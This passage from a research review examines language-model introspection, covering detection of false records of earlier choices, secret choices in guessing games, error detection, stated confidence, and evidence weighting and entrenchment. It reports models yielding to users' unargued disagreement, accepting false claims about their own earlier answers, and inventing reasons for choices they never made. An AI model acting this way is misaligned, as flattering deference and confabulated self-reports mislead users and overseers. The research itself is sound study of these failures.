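Wu then gave similar pairs to fifteen language models. Each model chose a response and explained why. If it chose B, Wu began the next message with "Great, so you preferred Response A" and asked what made A stronger. The model's first reply, with its choice and reasons, was still in the conversation.

Nine of the models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. Models accepted it more often when their original preference was weak, as measured by whether human raters had shared it.

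The models were much less firm when the user acknowledged their real choice but disagreed with it. When the user said that the other response was "much better" and that the model should reconsider, the median acceptance rate was 91.4% among the thirteen models with valid data. Most models that gave way could identify their earlier choice, since they had corrected the false claim about it. They changed it even though the user had offered no argument, much as Gemma gave up answers when an adviser no better than a coin toss disagreed. But preferring one response to another is partly a matter of taste, so deferring to the user is less clearly a mistake here than on a question about latitude.

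In another version, the models gave only the letter of their choice in the first turn, with no reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted 51.7% of the false claims, compared with 1.5% when its reasons were in the conversation. Wu concludes that such models detect a false claim by comparing it with the text of their earlier reply, rather than by monitoring their own choices.

Acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models and fell in one, while six detected nearly every false claim with or without reasons. DeepSeek-R1 failed to contradict the user half the time, even though the letter it had chosen was still in the conversation.

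Written reasons may make the contradiction harder to miss, because a page of arguments for B conflicts more openly with a request to praise A than a single letter does. Alternatively, a model that writes no reasons may have a weaker preference to begin with, and weak preferences were easier to reverse. Wu had also removed DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought, so the model could no longer read whatever considerations had led to its choice. An experimenter could separate these explanations by letting the model write its reasons, then either keeping or deleting them before making the false claim, so that the choice stays the same and only the record differs.

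### Memory or rereading

A model could detect a false record of its answer by rereading the conversation and working out what it would have answered, or by using activations it computed before it answered. Models store part of their activations for every token and use them to compute activations for later tokens, so information about an intended answer might still be available.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey asked Anthropic's Claude models to read a sentence and give the first word that came to mind, but forced them to answer with an unrelated word. When Lindsey then asked whether they had meant to say that word, they usually called it an accident. Lindsey next added a direction representing the forced word to the model's activations on the sentence, before the answer. Claude Opus 4.1 then accepted the word as its own more often and invented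 an explanation of why it had come to mind.

Adding the same direction after the forced word, at the follow-up question, did not have this effect. The text was unchanged, so if the model had only reread it, it would have given the same verdict as before. Its judgement must therefore have depended partly on activations from before the answer. The effect was strongest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and occurred only when Lindsey added the direction at certain layers.

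Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied longer answers from Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. For one of five topics, they asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, started its answer with words such as "Haggis is", and later asked whether someone else had written the beginning. Across the topics, the model gave a probability of between 56% and 99% that someone had. The researchers then replaced the stored activations for the question with those from a different one, such as a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 1% in four topics and to 16% in the fifth.

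The replacement worked even when Asvin G. and Lindsey made it after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. The model therefore seems to compare the answer with stored information about the question when asked for a verdict, rather than flagging the foreign words as it reads them. Asvin G. and Lindsey describe this stored information as the model's intent. But the replacement may also have changed which question the model took itself to be answering. The model could then see that an answer about haggis fit a question about haggis, without any record of what it had intended to say.

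Even if stored activations carry an intention, they cannot hold the result of a random choice that the model never wrote down. Kocakir and Ugurdag explain that these activations depend only on the text so far and the model's fixed weights. Chance enters only when the model picks a token. The activations can still hold a leaning that the prompt produces every time, such as a strong tendency to talk about one food.

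### Choosing in secret

Guessing games depend on this kind of unwritten choice. In Hangman, one player thinks of a word and the other guesses its letters. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had four reasoning models think of the word. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate, either the revealed word or another that fitted all the clues so far. A model passed if it confirmed the revealed word and no other.

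| Model | Passed, reasoning discarded after each turn | Passed, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% |

When the models could read their earlier reasoning, they usually had a secret word written down there and kept to it. Without that reasoning, they had only the clues, which fitted many words. Even with its reasoning, Qwen3 32B passed only 16% of the time when the secret was a patient's illness rather than a word.

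A model can also give consistent replies without having chosen anything. Kocakir and Ugurdag studied a game in which one player thinks of a five-digit number and scores the other's guesses by how many digits are right and how many are in the right place. They simulated a player who, on every turn, picks a new number at random from those that still fit all the earlier scores, uses it to score the guess and then forgets it. This player never contradicts itself, and its games average 5.92 guesses, exactly the same as an honest player's. Nobody could tell the two apart from their replies. In practice, models have trouble keeping track of so many constraints. When Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT's voice mode in November 2026, it contradicted itself in all five.

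Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested whether telling a model to choose secretly makes it choose. Shkolnikov gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and the instruction "Secretly choose one of them. Do not reveal it. Respond only with DONE." A program inserted the reply "DONE", so the text up to that point was the same in every run of a given game. Each model's activations must also have been the same across those runs, so no run could contain a secret choice that another lacked.

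When Shkolnikov asked a model which option it had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. The models could keep a choice reliably once it appeared in the text. When Shkolnikov stated in the prompt that the model's secret choice was, for example, number 8, the model gave that option about 99.9% of its probability. When Shkolnikov instead let the model name an option at random and left its answer in the conversation, its later answers matched that option about 99% of the time.

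Shifting answers about a secret do not necessarily show that a model has changed its mind. Luo and colleagues had earlier asked a model about its secret at several points in a guessing game, and took the shifting answers as a sign that its internal belief was drifting. Shkolnikov found similar shifts when the model had not chosen a secret, and almost none when the prompt had supplied one. Stable answers would not have proved that the model had made a choice either, because a model that nearly always favours the number 7 could name it every time without having selected it in that game.

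The inserted "DONE" gave the models no opportunity to think first. A reasoning model might write a number in its chain of thought, and a hidden choice would then exist for as long as the system kept that text. Instructing a model to choose does not ensure that it does, and asking it afterwards does not reveal whether it did. When Shkolnikov also asked the models why they had chosen their option, they gave reasons for whichever one they had by then named, although they had not made a choice when they were supposed to.

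## Confidence and error detection after an answer

In the advice experiments, Gemma gave up an answer because another party disagreed with it. A model that rechecks its own work has to find the error without an adviser, and it is not obvious how it could. If the same internal signal both picks the answer and sets the model's confidence in it, no other answer can ever look better by that signal, because the model has already given the one that scores highest on it.

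### One signal or two

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, compare three ways a decision-maker can form confidence. In a choice between left and right, let d be 1 if "right" is correct and −1 if "left" is. The decision-maker receives a noisy sample X, with mean d and standard deviation σ, and chooses "right" if X is above zero.

In a first-order model, confidence comes from the same sample as the choice. By Bayes' rule,

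confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|X|/σ²))

This is never below 50%. Someone like this can be very unsure, but can never conclude that they have probably made a mistake.

In a post-decisional model, the person receives another sample after the choice and adds it to the first, as in the diffusion models with continued accumulation. If the new sample opposes the choice strongly enough, the total changes sign and confidence in the choice drops below 50%.

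In a second-order model, a person's choice and their confidence in it come from separate samples of evidence, which may be partly correlated. The person has no direct access to the sample behind the choice and has to infer it from what they chose, much as they would when judging somebody else's decision. If they are usually correct, having chosen "right" is itself evidence that the answer is "right", even when the confidence sample favours neither side.

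The table gives a worked example in which σ is 1 for every sample, so 84% of first choices are correct. The second-order model's two samples are independent.

| Model | Wrong choices detected | Right choices mistaken for errors |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0% | 0% |
| Post-decisional | 67% | 3% |
| Second-order | 57% | 3% |

The post-decisional model detects more errors here because it keeps the whole first sample, while the second-order model keeps only the choice. Error detection therefore rules out the simplest first-order model, but continued accumulation of evidence remains a plausible alternative to second-order confidence.

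The two can be told apart by whether a person's own action affects their confidence. Fleming and Daw predict that people who rate their confidence after responding will separate right answers from wrong ones better than people who rate it before, and will be less confident on average. They cite an anagram experiment in which separation was better after responding, but the drop in confidence was not statistically significant. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports better separation in two experiments and lower confidence in one of them. Better separation alone doesn't settle the question, because people who rate their confidence later may also have processed more evidence.

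### How quickly people correct themselves

Rabbitt (1966) gave people rapid choice tasks with four or ten possible responses. They corrected their errors 100–150 milliseconds faster than they made equivalent correct responses. In a later study, Rabbitt found that people were faster and more accurate at correcting an error with the right response than at reporting it with a single signal used for all errors. They must have known which response they should have made, not just that they had made an error.

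Corrections can follow an error within 10–20 milliseconds, according to Yeung and Summerfield, and people sometimes make them even when told not to. That is too little time to start a new evaluation, so the right response must already have been being prepared when the error occurred. Continued accumulation of evidence explains these fast corrections. It also explains why people monitor their errors less well when the stimulus is very brief, since there is then less evidence left to process after the response. But Fleming and Daw suggest that some error detection is too fast for a single running total, and that evidence against a response may build up in parallel with evidence for it.

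Being aware of an error seems to require more than correcting it. People report errors more slowly than they correct them, and distraction interferes more with reporting. In one eye-movement task, participants corrected all of their errors but noticed only half. A reasoning model might also do one without the other, writing "wait" without revising its answer or revising its answer without mentioning an error.

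### When a model checks a short answer

The probabilities a language model gives to possible answers are an obvious first-order signal, since they determine which answer it writes. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested this signal in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, using simple visual judgements such as which of two patches has more contrast. As the difference between the patches grew, the model's preference for its chosen answer got stronger on correct trials and weaker on errors. A single noisy signal behind both choice and confidence would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not exclude a second signal, because Fleming and Daw had shown that all three of their models produce it. The pattern disappeared on complex visual reasoning.

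The most direct study of error detection is *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* by Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026). They asked Gemma 3 27B 7,227 trivia questions and told it to answer without reasoning. Its answers were usually one to three tokens long. The model always chose its most probable token, so random sampling did not affect the answers. They then showed it each question with its own answer and asked whether the answer was correct, yes or no. Finally, they asked what it believed the correct answer was.

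Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. When checking, the model accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. More than four in five of the answers it rejected were wrong. It then changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong ones it had accepted, but only about a third of these changes produced a right answer.

The second attempt removed a net 15% of first errors, by the measure used earlier for mathematics. This is less than later reasoning removed on MATH-500 but more than it removed on AIME 2024.

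The rise in accuracy may not come entirely from detecting errors. The first answers contained no reasoning, but the second ones were often long and included some, which could have helped the model recall the fact. The researchers are right that random resampling cannot explain the gain, but the added reasoning might. A comparison group that answered again at the same length, without seeing or checking the first answer, would separate the effect of reasoning from that of error detection.

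Rejecting an answer is also weaker evidence for a second signal than it seems, because the 50% floor on first-order confidence applies only when there are two options. On an open question, a model's best guess might have a probability of 30%, so the model should rate it as probably wrong even without a better answer. Stronger evidence is that, among wrong answers, the model's stated confidence helped predict which ones it would reject, while the probabilities of the answer's tokens did not (AUC 0.48). Even this is inconclusive, because the probability of a written answer depends partly on its wording. For example, a model may assign a high probability to one person but split it between the full name and the surname.

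### The activations just after the answer

The researchers next trained probes on the activations at the line break that follows the answer. The request to check comes later in the text, so it could not have affected these activations. The table compares the probes with the best combination of the model's outward signals, such as token probabilities and stated confidence, only on questions that the model first got wrong.

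| What the AUC measures | Outward signals | Activations after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model rejects its answer | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Whether it then changes the answer | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Whether the changed answer is right | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The activations predicted almost perfectly which errors the model would detect, but much less well which ones it could correct. The 0.61 figure is based on 856 changed answers.

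Correction was easier to predict in other settings. The AUC was 0.77 for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.86 when Gemma classified whether one sentence follows from another. It was 0.81–0.86 when the researchers gave Gemma wrong answers written by GPT-4o and labelled them as a candidate's answers. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this last result to a larger and more varied set of changed answers. Another likely reason is that Gemma had answered many of these questions correctly itself, so the probe only had to detect whether Gemma could answer the question correctly.

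Gemma also detected the planted errors more easily than its own, even when the planted ones were plausible. This difference could arise without any bias toward its own answers, because its own errors are the wrong answers it initially rated most plausible, and the same network has to check them.

To test whether the model uses the activations at the line break, the researchers first replaced the input embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions. The model could then hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, and its d′, a measure of discrimination that is zero for guessing, fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activations at one token and one layer at a time. Restoring the line break's activations at layer 30 of 62 recovered about 74% of the lost discrimination. Restoring those of tokens shortly after the line break recovered none, although a probe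 could predict the verdict from their activations too.

In the opposite test, the researchers left the answer intact and replaced only the activations at the line break with an average. The model checked its answers as well as before. Replacing the activations at the last token of the answer badly disrupted its checking, and at some middle layers, replacing both sets did more damage than replacing those at the last token alone. The line break therefore seems to hold a usable copy of information that is also available at the end of the answer. The copy is sufficient for much of the model's error detection but not necessary for it.

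### How stated confidence forms

Restoring the line break might have worked just because it brought back the content of the answer, which the model could then judge afresh. An earlier companion paper, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), addresses this possibility for confidence. It examines whether a model works out its confidence when asked for it, or has already done so by the end of its answer and retrieves the result.

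In one experiment, Gemma 3 27B saw a question with its earlier answer and chose a confidence level from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Steering the activations at the line break raised or lowered the rating. Steering at the token after the line break had no effect, nor did steering at the token just before the answer, from which the model had generated the answer. If the rating simply reflected the strength of the signal that picked the answer, steering at the token before the answer should have changed the rating.

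They then swapped the line-break activations between questions. Replacing the activations from a question on which the model was confident with those from a question on which it was not lowered the model's confidence, although the question and answer in the text stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence had much less effect, so the activations must carry information about confidence itself, beyond the content of an answer.

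A further experiment traced the route this information takes. Each token in a language model draws on earlier ones through a mechanism called attention, which researchers can block between chosen tokens. Using a short prompt, Kumaran and colleagues blocked the final token, where the model gives its rating, from attending to the question and answer. About 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control condition. Blocking the final token from attending to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, with the effect appearing at earlier layers. The model therefore seems to assess the answer at the line break and retrieve the result later. With a longer prompt, blocking the direct route made no difference, probably because the information also travelled through the tokens in between.

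Probabilities of the answer's tokens explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Adding the activations at the line break explained another 38%.

Both papers interpret these results as second-order confidence. There is good evidence that stated confidence does more than report token probabilities. The evidence against continued accumulation is weaker, because the model is still processing the question at the line break and may be extending the evaluation that produced the answer. Gemma's confidence rose when it could see its own earlier answer, as a second-order model predicts, but a tendency to repeat itself would produce the same rise.

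### Confidence as readiness to stand by an answer

A signal can affect what a model does with its answer without being a good guide to whether the answer is right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) let models decline to answer. Steering Gemma 3 27B towards high confidence made it decline less often, and steering it towards low confidence made it decline more often. In all four models tested, stated confidence helped predict these refusals even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. However, stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

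Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, examined this mismatch with a two-phase design from animal research. In the original version, a rat smells a mixture of two odours and goes left or right according to which is stronger. It can then wait for a possible reward or leave to start another trial. A rat that doubts its choice should leave sooner, so its willingness to wait is a measure of confidence.

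In the version for language models, the model first answers a question and separately states its confidence, without knowing what comes next. In the second phase, it sees its answer again and either commits to it, in which case a fictitious user will see it, or replaces it with "I don't know". Here the experimenter measures confidence separately from the decision to commit, which the experiments with rats could not do. Kumaran then compared how well the stated confidence predicted each of two outcomes:

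gap = AUC for whether the model commits − AUC for whether the answer is right

Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale, the gap averaged 0.16. For token probabilities it was close to zero.

A simple threshold could produce such a gap even if confidence were perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model states 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% confidence equally often, its answers at each level are right at the stated rate, and it commits to an answer whenever its confidence is above 60%. Confidence then predicts the decision perfectly, with an AUC of 1, but its AUC for correctness is only 0.76, because some answers at 90% are wrong and some at 30% are right. The gap is 0.24, larger than the average in the study.

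Kumaran tried to rule this explanation out. He used token probabilities as a stand-in for the evidence that an answer is right, and removed the part of stated confidence that they could predict. He reasoned that if confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should be noise and predict neither whether the model would commit nor whether the answer was right. In the four models without extended reasoning, the remainder still predicted commitment (median AUC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). He concluded that stated confidence contains a separate component, a readiness to commit.

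That reasoning holds only if the noise affects the stated confidence and not the decision. A model might apply its threshold to the same imperfect estimate it states. Errors in that estimate would then affect both the stated confidence and the decision, and the remainder would predict the decision but not correctness, which is what Kumaran found. Small errors would be enough. For a model that commits half the time, the AUC formula used earlier for probes gives 0.64 when errors make up about a tenth of the variation in the estimate.

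The remainder could therefore be a willingness to commit that is unrelated to correctness, or a mistaken belief about correctness, as when a model overrates its knowledge of a subject. A user should be equally wary of the stated confidence in both cases. The difference matters for post-decision processing because a model with a mistaken belief is still evaluating its answer, even though it does so poorly.

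Kumaran also examined the internals of Gemma 4 31B. Just after the answer, before any mention of committing, a probe predicted whether the model would commit to the answer with an AUC of 0.94, and whether the answer was correct with an AUC of 0.66. At the end of the question, the AUCs were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the decision appeared after the model had answered. Steering along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often the model committed, though the effect was clearer when steering towards low confidence. Steering along a direction specific to token probabilities also changed how often it committed.

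Some difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is expected, because whether the model commits depends on the model and the text in its context, while whether it is right also depends on facts it may not have learned. Still, in both this study and the error-detection study, the activations were better at predicting what the model would do with its answer than what it should do. In the latter, activations after the answer predicted whether the model would reject an error much better than whether it could correct one.

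### From short answers to long reasoning

These experiments show that models can evaluate an answer after giving it. How far this extends to reasoning models depends on the finding. Kumaran's gap appeared in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and question set. In those tests, the models could read their own chain of thought when stating their confidence and deciding whether to commit. Kumaran did not examine the reasoning models' activations.

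The companion paper examined a reasoning model, the 24-billion-parameter Magistral Small, after it had written a chain of thought. Restoring or swapping the activations at the line break after the final answer changed the model's stated confidence, as in Gemma, but replacing them with an average had no effect. A probe could read the model's confidence increasingly well as the reasoning progressed, and by the last token about as well as at the line break. The model could therefore probably retrieve its confidence from other positions.

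The causal tests of error detection, however, used only short answers without a chain of thought. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may have learned to use the same signal at intermediate answers to decide when to backtrack, but they did not test this. They also prompted their model to check its answer, whereas a reasoning model has to start the check itself during a long chain of thought and may accept an intermediate answer that it would have rejected if prompted to check it.

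## How evidence is weighted from first to last

A decision-maker that can catch its own errors may still weigh evidence badly, for example by giving the most weight to the latest evidence. Under balanced integration, equally strong evidence counts equally wherever it falls in the sequence. Researchers have tested whether people and language models weigh evidence this way by comparing the influence of early and late evidence. They have also tested whether a model's starting belief predicts the direction in which it will change.

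### What an integration kernel measures

An integration kernel is a curve showing how strongly evidence at each moment influences the final choice. Suppose someone sees five letters and has to say whether A or B appeared more often. Each A adds the weight for its position to a total, and each B subtracts the weight for its position. The person answers A if the total is positive and B if it is negative.

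| Weights from first to last | A A B B B | B B B A A |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | −1, answers B | −1, answers B |
| Early bias (1.5, 1.25, 1, 0.75, 0.5) | +0.5, answers A | −2.5, answers B |
| Late bias (0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25, 1.5) | −2.5, answers B | +0.5, answers A |

B is the right answer both times, and each biased set of weights gets one sequence wrong. A single answer does not reveal the weights, so researchers collect answers to many sequences and fit an equation such as

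preference for A = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅ + error

Here x₁ to x₅ are the +1s and −1s, and b is a constant preference for one letter. The kernel is the set of fitted weights plotted in order.

People seldom weigh evidence equally over time. *A divisive model of evidence accumulation explains uneven weighting of evidence* (Keung, Hagen and Wilson, 2020) reports an experiment in which 133 people heard one-second trains of 20 clicks and judged which ear had received more. About 53% gave most weight to the middle clicks, 31% to the early ones and 4% to the late ones, while 12% weighted them all equally. The uneven weights accounted for about 27% of errors. The pattern also depends on how long the evidence is shown. In *Non-monotonic Temporal-Weighting Indicates a Dynamically Modulated Evidence-Integration Mechanism* (Bronfman, Brezis and Usher, 2016), people compared the brightness of two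 discs. Early evidence counted most over one or two seconds, but over three seconds the beginning and the end both counted more than the middle.

An early bias could reflect commitment, because someone who stops accumulating evidence at a bound ignores everything afterwards. This lowers the average weight of late evidence. But *Strategic and Dynamic Temporal Weighting for Perceptual Decisions in Humans and Macaques* shows that people and monkeys can also change how they weight evidence to suit the task, so the shape of a weighting kernel is not enough to identify its cause.

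A better test of commitment is to add a choice partway through and see whether the kernel changes. *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* did this with the two streams of numbers or dots described earlier. The second stream counted more than the first after a response unrelated to the evidence, but the first counted more after a choice.

### A first frame that still matters after the choice

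Turner, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2022), in *An initial ‘snapshot’ of sensory information biases the likelihood and speed*, examined how evidence from before a choice affects later changes of mind. Four people each completed a very large number of trials, in which they pressed a key to say which of two flickering grey squares was brighter. The squares stayed on screen for another 1.5 seconds, during which participants could change their answer. Each square's brightness varied at random every 13.33 milliseconds, so the researchers could measure each frame's influence separately.

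Participants changed their minds on 23.9% of trials, and accuracy rose from 67.0% to 80.1%. They corrected 56% of their wrong first answers and gave up 8% of their right ones.

When the first frame strongly favoured the initial choice, participants were less likely to reverse it. They were also slower when they did, although the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.039). The extended diffusion model of Resulaj and colleagues predicts neither effect. In that model, every initial choice is made when the evidence reaches the same bound, so a strong first frame only means that the frames between it and the choice contributed less.

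Turner and colleagues explain the result by assuming that the first frame biases the drift towards the side it favoured, and that this bias fades with time. The first frame therefore affects both the approach to the bound and how later evidence accumulates. The effect is modest, and evidence from 200–400 milliseconds after the squares appeared still predicted changes of mind better than evidence from the first 200 milliseconds.

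### Counting letters with and without thinking

In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) measured integration kernels in seven language models. The prompt named two target letters, and each later turn of the conversation showed one letter. In the baseline condition, a model saw 40 letters, 22 of one target and 18 of the other, and had to say which had appeared more often. Other conditions changed the number of letters, the size of the difference, or the share of irrelevant letters.

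The researchers inserted the reply "WAIT" after every letter except the last, so the model always saw the whole sequence. They then copied the conversation and had the model answer directly in one copy and after thinking in the other.

Each answer's score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right letter, so lower is better and an even guess scores 0.69. On average, direct answers scored worse than a guess in all but the two conditions with the largest proportional differences. The score penalises confident errors heavily, so a model can score worse than a guess even if it is right more than half the time. For example, a model that always gave its answer a 95% probability and was right 70% of the time would average 0.93.

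The direct answers depended mostly on the last few letters, slightly on the first letter, and hardly at all on the middle of the sequence. After thinking, scores improved at every length and difficulty, and letters at all positions had nearly equal influence. Both answers followed exactly the same conversation, so the improvement must have come from what happened between the last letter and the answer. For the three Qwen models, the random sampling settings also differed between the two modes.

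Thinking restored the influence of letters that had barely affected the direct answer. This would be hard to explain if the reasoning only justified the answer the model would have given immediately. However, a flat kernel does not identify the model's method, because any method that reliably finds the majority will weight the letters equally.

### Building a count or reading one out

Xue and colleagues consider two explanations. The construction hypothesis is that the model has no usable count when it reads the last letter, so it builds one by thinking. The readout hypothesis is that the model has already formed a count while reading, and thinking helps it use that count in its answer.

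In the four models where attention could be recorded, the token that produced the answer attended mainly to the first and last letters, with or without thinking. The flat kernel therefore did not come from that token attending more evenly to the letters. This does not rule out readout, since a running count could be stored at the last letter, and reading it would also draw attention there.

The written reasoning supports construction more directly. In the traces the researchers selected, the models went back through the letters in order, wrote out intermediate counts and sometimes checked them. They then attended partly to those counts when giving the final answer. Reasoning also got much longer as the number of letters grew, but only slightly shorter as the difference between the targets became clearer. Recounting should take longer for 60 letters than for 20, whereas reading out a finished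 count should take about the same time for both.

These observations are inconclusive. The researchers chose the traces as illustrations, although they report that most others they inspected looked similar. Attention to a written count does not prove that the count determined the answer, and a model might recount at length even if it already had a usable total. Xue and colleagues did not probe the activations for a running count, but they suggest doing so after each letter and changing the written counts to see whether the answer changes accordingly.

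Practice did not help the models count without thinking first. In a second experiment, they played ten games of 20 letters this way in one conversation and learned after each game whether they were right. Over the games, they gave less probability to the right answer, their choices became less random, and the last letter gained even more influence.

The study strongly supports the claim that reasoning can integrate evidence, but it does not test processing after commitment. In the main experiment, no model could choose before it had seen every letter. In the repeated games, a model could answer early, but answering ended the game, so it never saw later evidence that might have changed its answer. One trace includes a second pass through the letters, but the researchers did not test whether such a recheck could overturn an answer. The models were also fairly small, with at most 12 billion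 parameters active per token.

### Gathering evidence and drawing conclusions from it

*Counting on Thinking* gives the model all its evidence. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates the skill of choosing evidence from the skill of using it. Each game had four buttons, one that showed red 90% of the time and three that showed red half the time. A player pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then named the biased button. Some buttons were unavailable in some rounds.

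Forty-six people played 100 games each and were right about 61% of the time, roughly the same as the best language models. The best possible strategy is right 67.8% of the time. To find out where a player fell short, the researchers calculated how well a perfect reasoner would have done with that player's observations. The gap between the best strategy and the perfect reasoner is the sampling loss, which comes from pressing uninformative buttons. The gap between the perfect reasoner and the player is the inference loss, which comes from drawing the wrong conclusion.

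| | Sampling loss (percentage points) | Inference loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 | 2.9 |

In the eight models tested at both low and high reasoning effort, more reasoning reduced inference loss by 10.9 points on average but sampling loss by only 3.0.

Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a memory parameter, β. Like a kernel, it describes how observations are weighted, but with a single number. If β is zero, every observation counts equally. If it is positive, older observations count less, and if it is negative, each new observation counts less than the one before. With β = −0.5, for example, the fifth observation has 14% of the weight of the first. Extended reasoning usually moved β towards zero.

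A negative β, which the researchers call "stubborn", means that late evidence loses weight whether it supports the favoured option or opposes it, so it is not a bias towards that option. Some experiments found a similar general loss of sensitivity in people after a choice.

In one game, the evidence favoured button C until about round 11, then favoured A. With high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b's activations moved from the region associated with choosing C to the region associated with A, and stayed there from round 14. With low effort, the model was more stubborn, and its activations remained near C to the end. The shift at high effort resembles a change of mind, because the best strategy is to press the button that currently seems most likely to be biased, so each press indicates a leaning. But this is a single example, and pressing a button for information does not commit a player to an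 answer.

### When the starting belief predicts the update

Kernels require evidence that an experimenter can score, such as letters or colours. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, developed a measure for questions where nobody can say how much each argument should count. It uses the property, derived earlier, that a rational belief has no predictable direction. For each question, the researchers record the belief b before some reasoning and the change Δb after it, both as probabilities of the same fixed answer. They then fit a straight line across questions:

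Δb = β₀ + M·b + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If M is positive, high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, so the model moves further in the direction it was already leaning. He et al. call this belief entrenchment. The table gives two invented sets of four questions each.

| Belief before | Change in set 1 | Change in set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −3 points | +3 points |
| 40% | −1 point | −3 points |
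| 60% | +1 point | −3 points |
| 80% | +3 points | +3 points |
| Martingale Score | 0.1 | 0 |

The score for set 1 is 0.02 divided by 0.20, or 0.1. The 0.02 is the sum of four products, each a starting belief's distance from the average of 50% multiplied by that belief's change, and the 0.20 is the sum of the squared distances. Beliefs move more in set 2, but the starting belief does not predict the direction.

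He and colleagues calculated the score for each step of reasoning, so the effect of a small score can build up over several steps. If the score is 0.1 and beliefs move away from 50%, a belief of 60% reaches about 66% after five steps.

The researchers tested six models, under varied instructions, on forecasting questions, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view, and decisions on whether to accept academic papers. With chain-of-thought reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. Telling models to be critical of their own beliefs made almost no difference overall.

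Greater entrenchment was also associated with worse forecasts. The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. The Brier score worsened from slightly below 0.25 at a Martingale Score of zero to slightly above 0.25 at a Martingale Score of 0.04. This is a correlation across models and instructions, so it does not prove that entrenchment caused the errors. The researchers report in their limitations section that they did not find the same relationship for paper decisions.

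### Whose belief the score measures

GPT-4o, not the models themselves, supplied the beliefs used in these calculations. It read the reasoning and gave its own probability as an "independent third-party observer", including one for the point before the first step, so the score measures how the reasoning would change a reader's belief. This is useful for judging whether a text is one-sided, but a model could write a one-sided argument without changing its own belief. Other judges, including two people who rated about 20 problems each, broadly agreed with GPT-4o, but they were rating the same text.

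Hindsight could also raise the score, even for a perfectly rational reasoner, because GPT-4o received all the steps together when it filled in the belief for each one. It was told to use only the text up to that point, but it may not have ignored the later steps. Suppose belief starts at 50% on every question, then rises to 70% on half of them and falls to 30% on the rest. A judge influenced by the ending might record the starting beliefs as 55% and 45% respectively, which would then predict the direction of every change. Revealing the steps to the judge one at a time would remove this problem.

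A positive score can also come from too little confidence at the start. If a model starts with 60% confidence in answers that are right 80% of the time, and reasoning raises its confidence to 80%, the change is predictable but makes its confidence more accurate. This explanation is less likely for forecasting, because the score is linked with poor forecasts. It is a greater concern in mathematics, where a reasoning model may start unsure and then work out the answer.

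DeepSeek-R1, the one reasoning model in the main comparison, was significantly less entrenched than the others. He and colleagues say they did not study reasoning models systematically, so their main result applies mostly to models that reason step by step when prompted.

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) tested the martingale property without using arguments, by sampling repeatedly from Llama-3.1-8B on commonsense questions. The model's average belief drifted over the first samples and then settled. The paper concludes that the violation is largely temporary on such questions, although a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property to hold.

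### Confidence as the reasoning gets longer

Reasoning that mainly reinforces an answer should raise confidence faster than accuracy. Several studies have looked for this effect by measuring calibration. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested how well models judge experts' confidence in statements about climate and health. Larger reasoning budgets made the models more overconfident and could not supply the information they lacked. Reasoning models judged 48.7% of the statements correctly, while models that could search for evidence reached 89.3%.

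*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. From low to high effort, calibration error rose by about 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Because all the answers in this group were wrong, calibration error equals average confidence, so the rise means that extra reasoning can strengthen belief in a wrong answer. The result doesn't show whether extra reasoning harms calibration overall, because the selection leaves out every wrong answer that more reasoning corrected.

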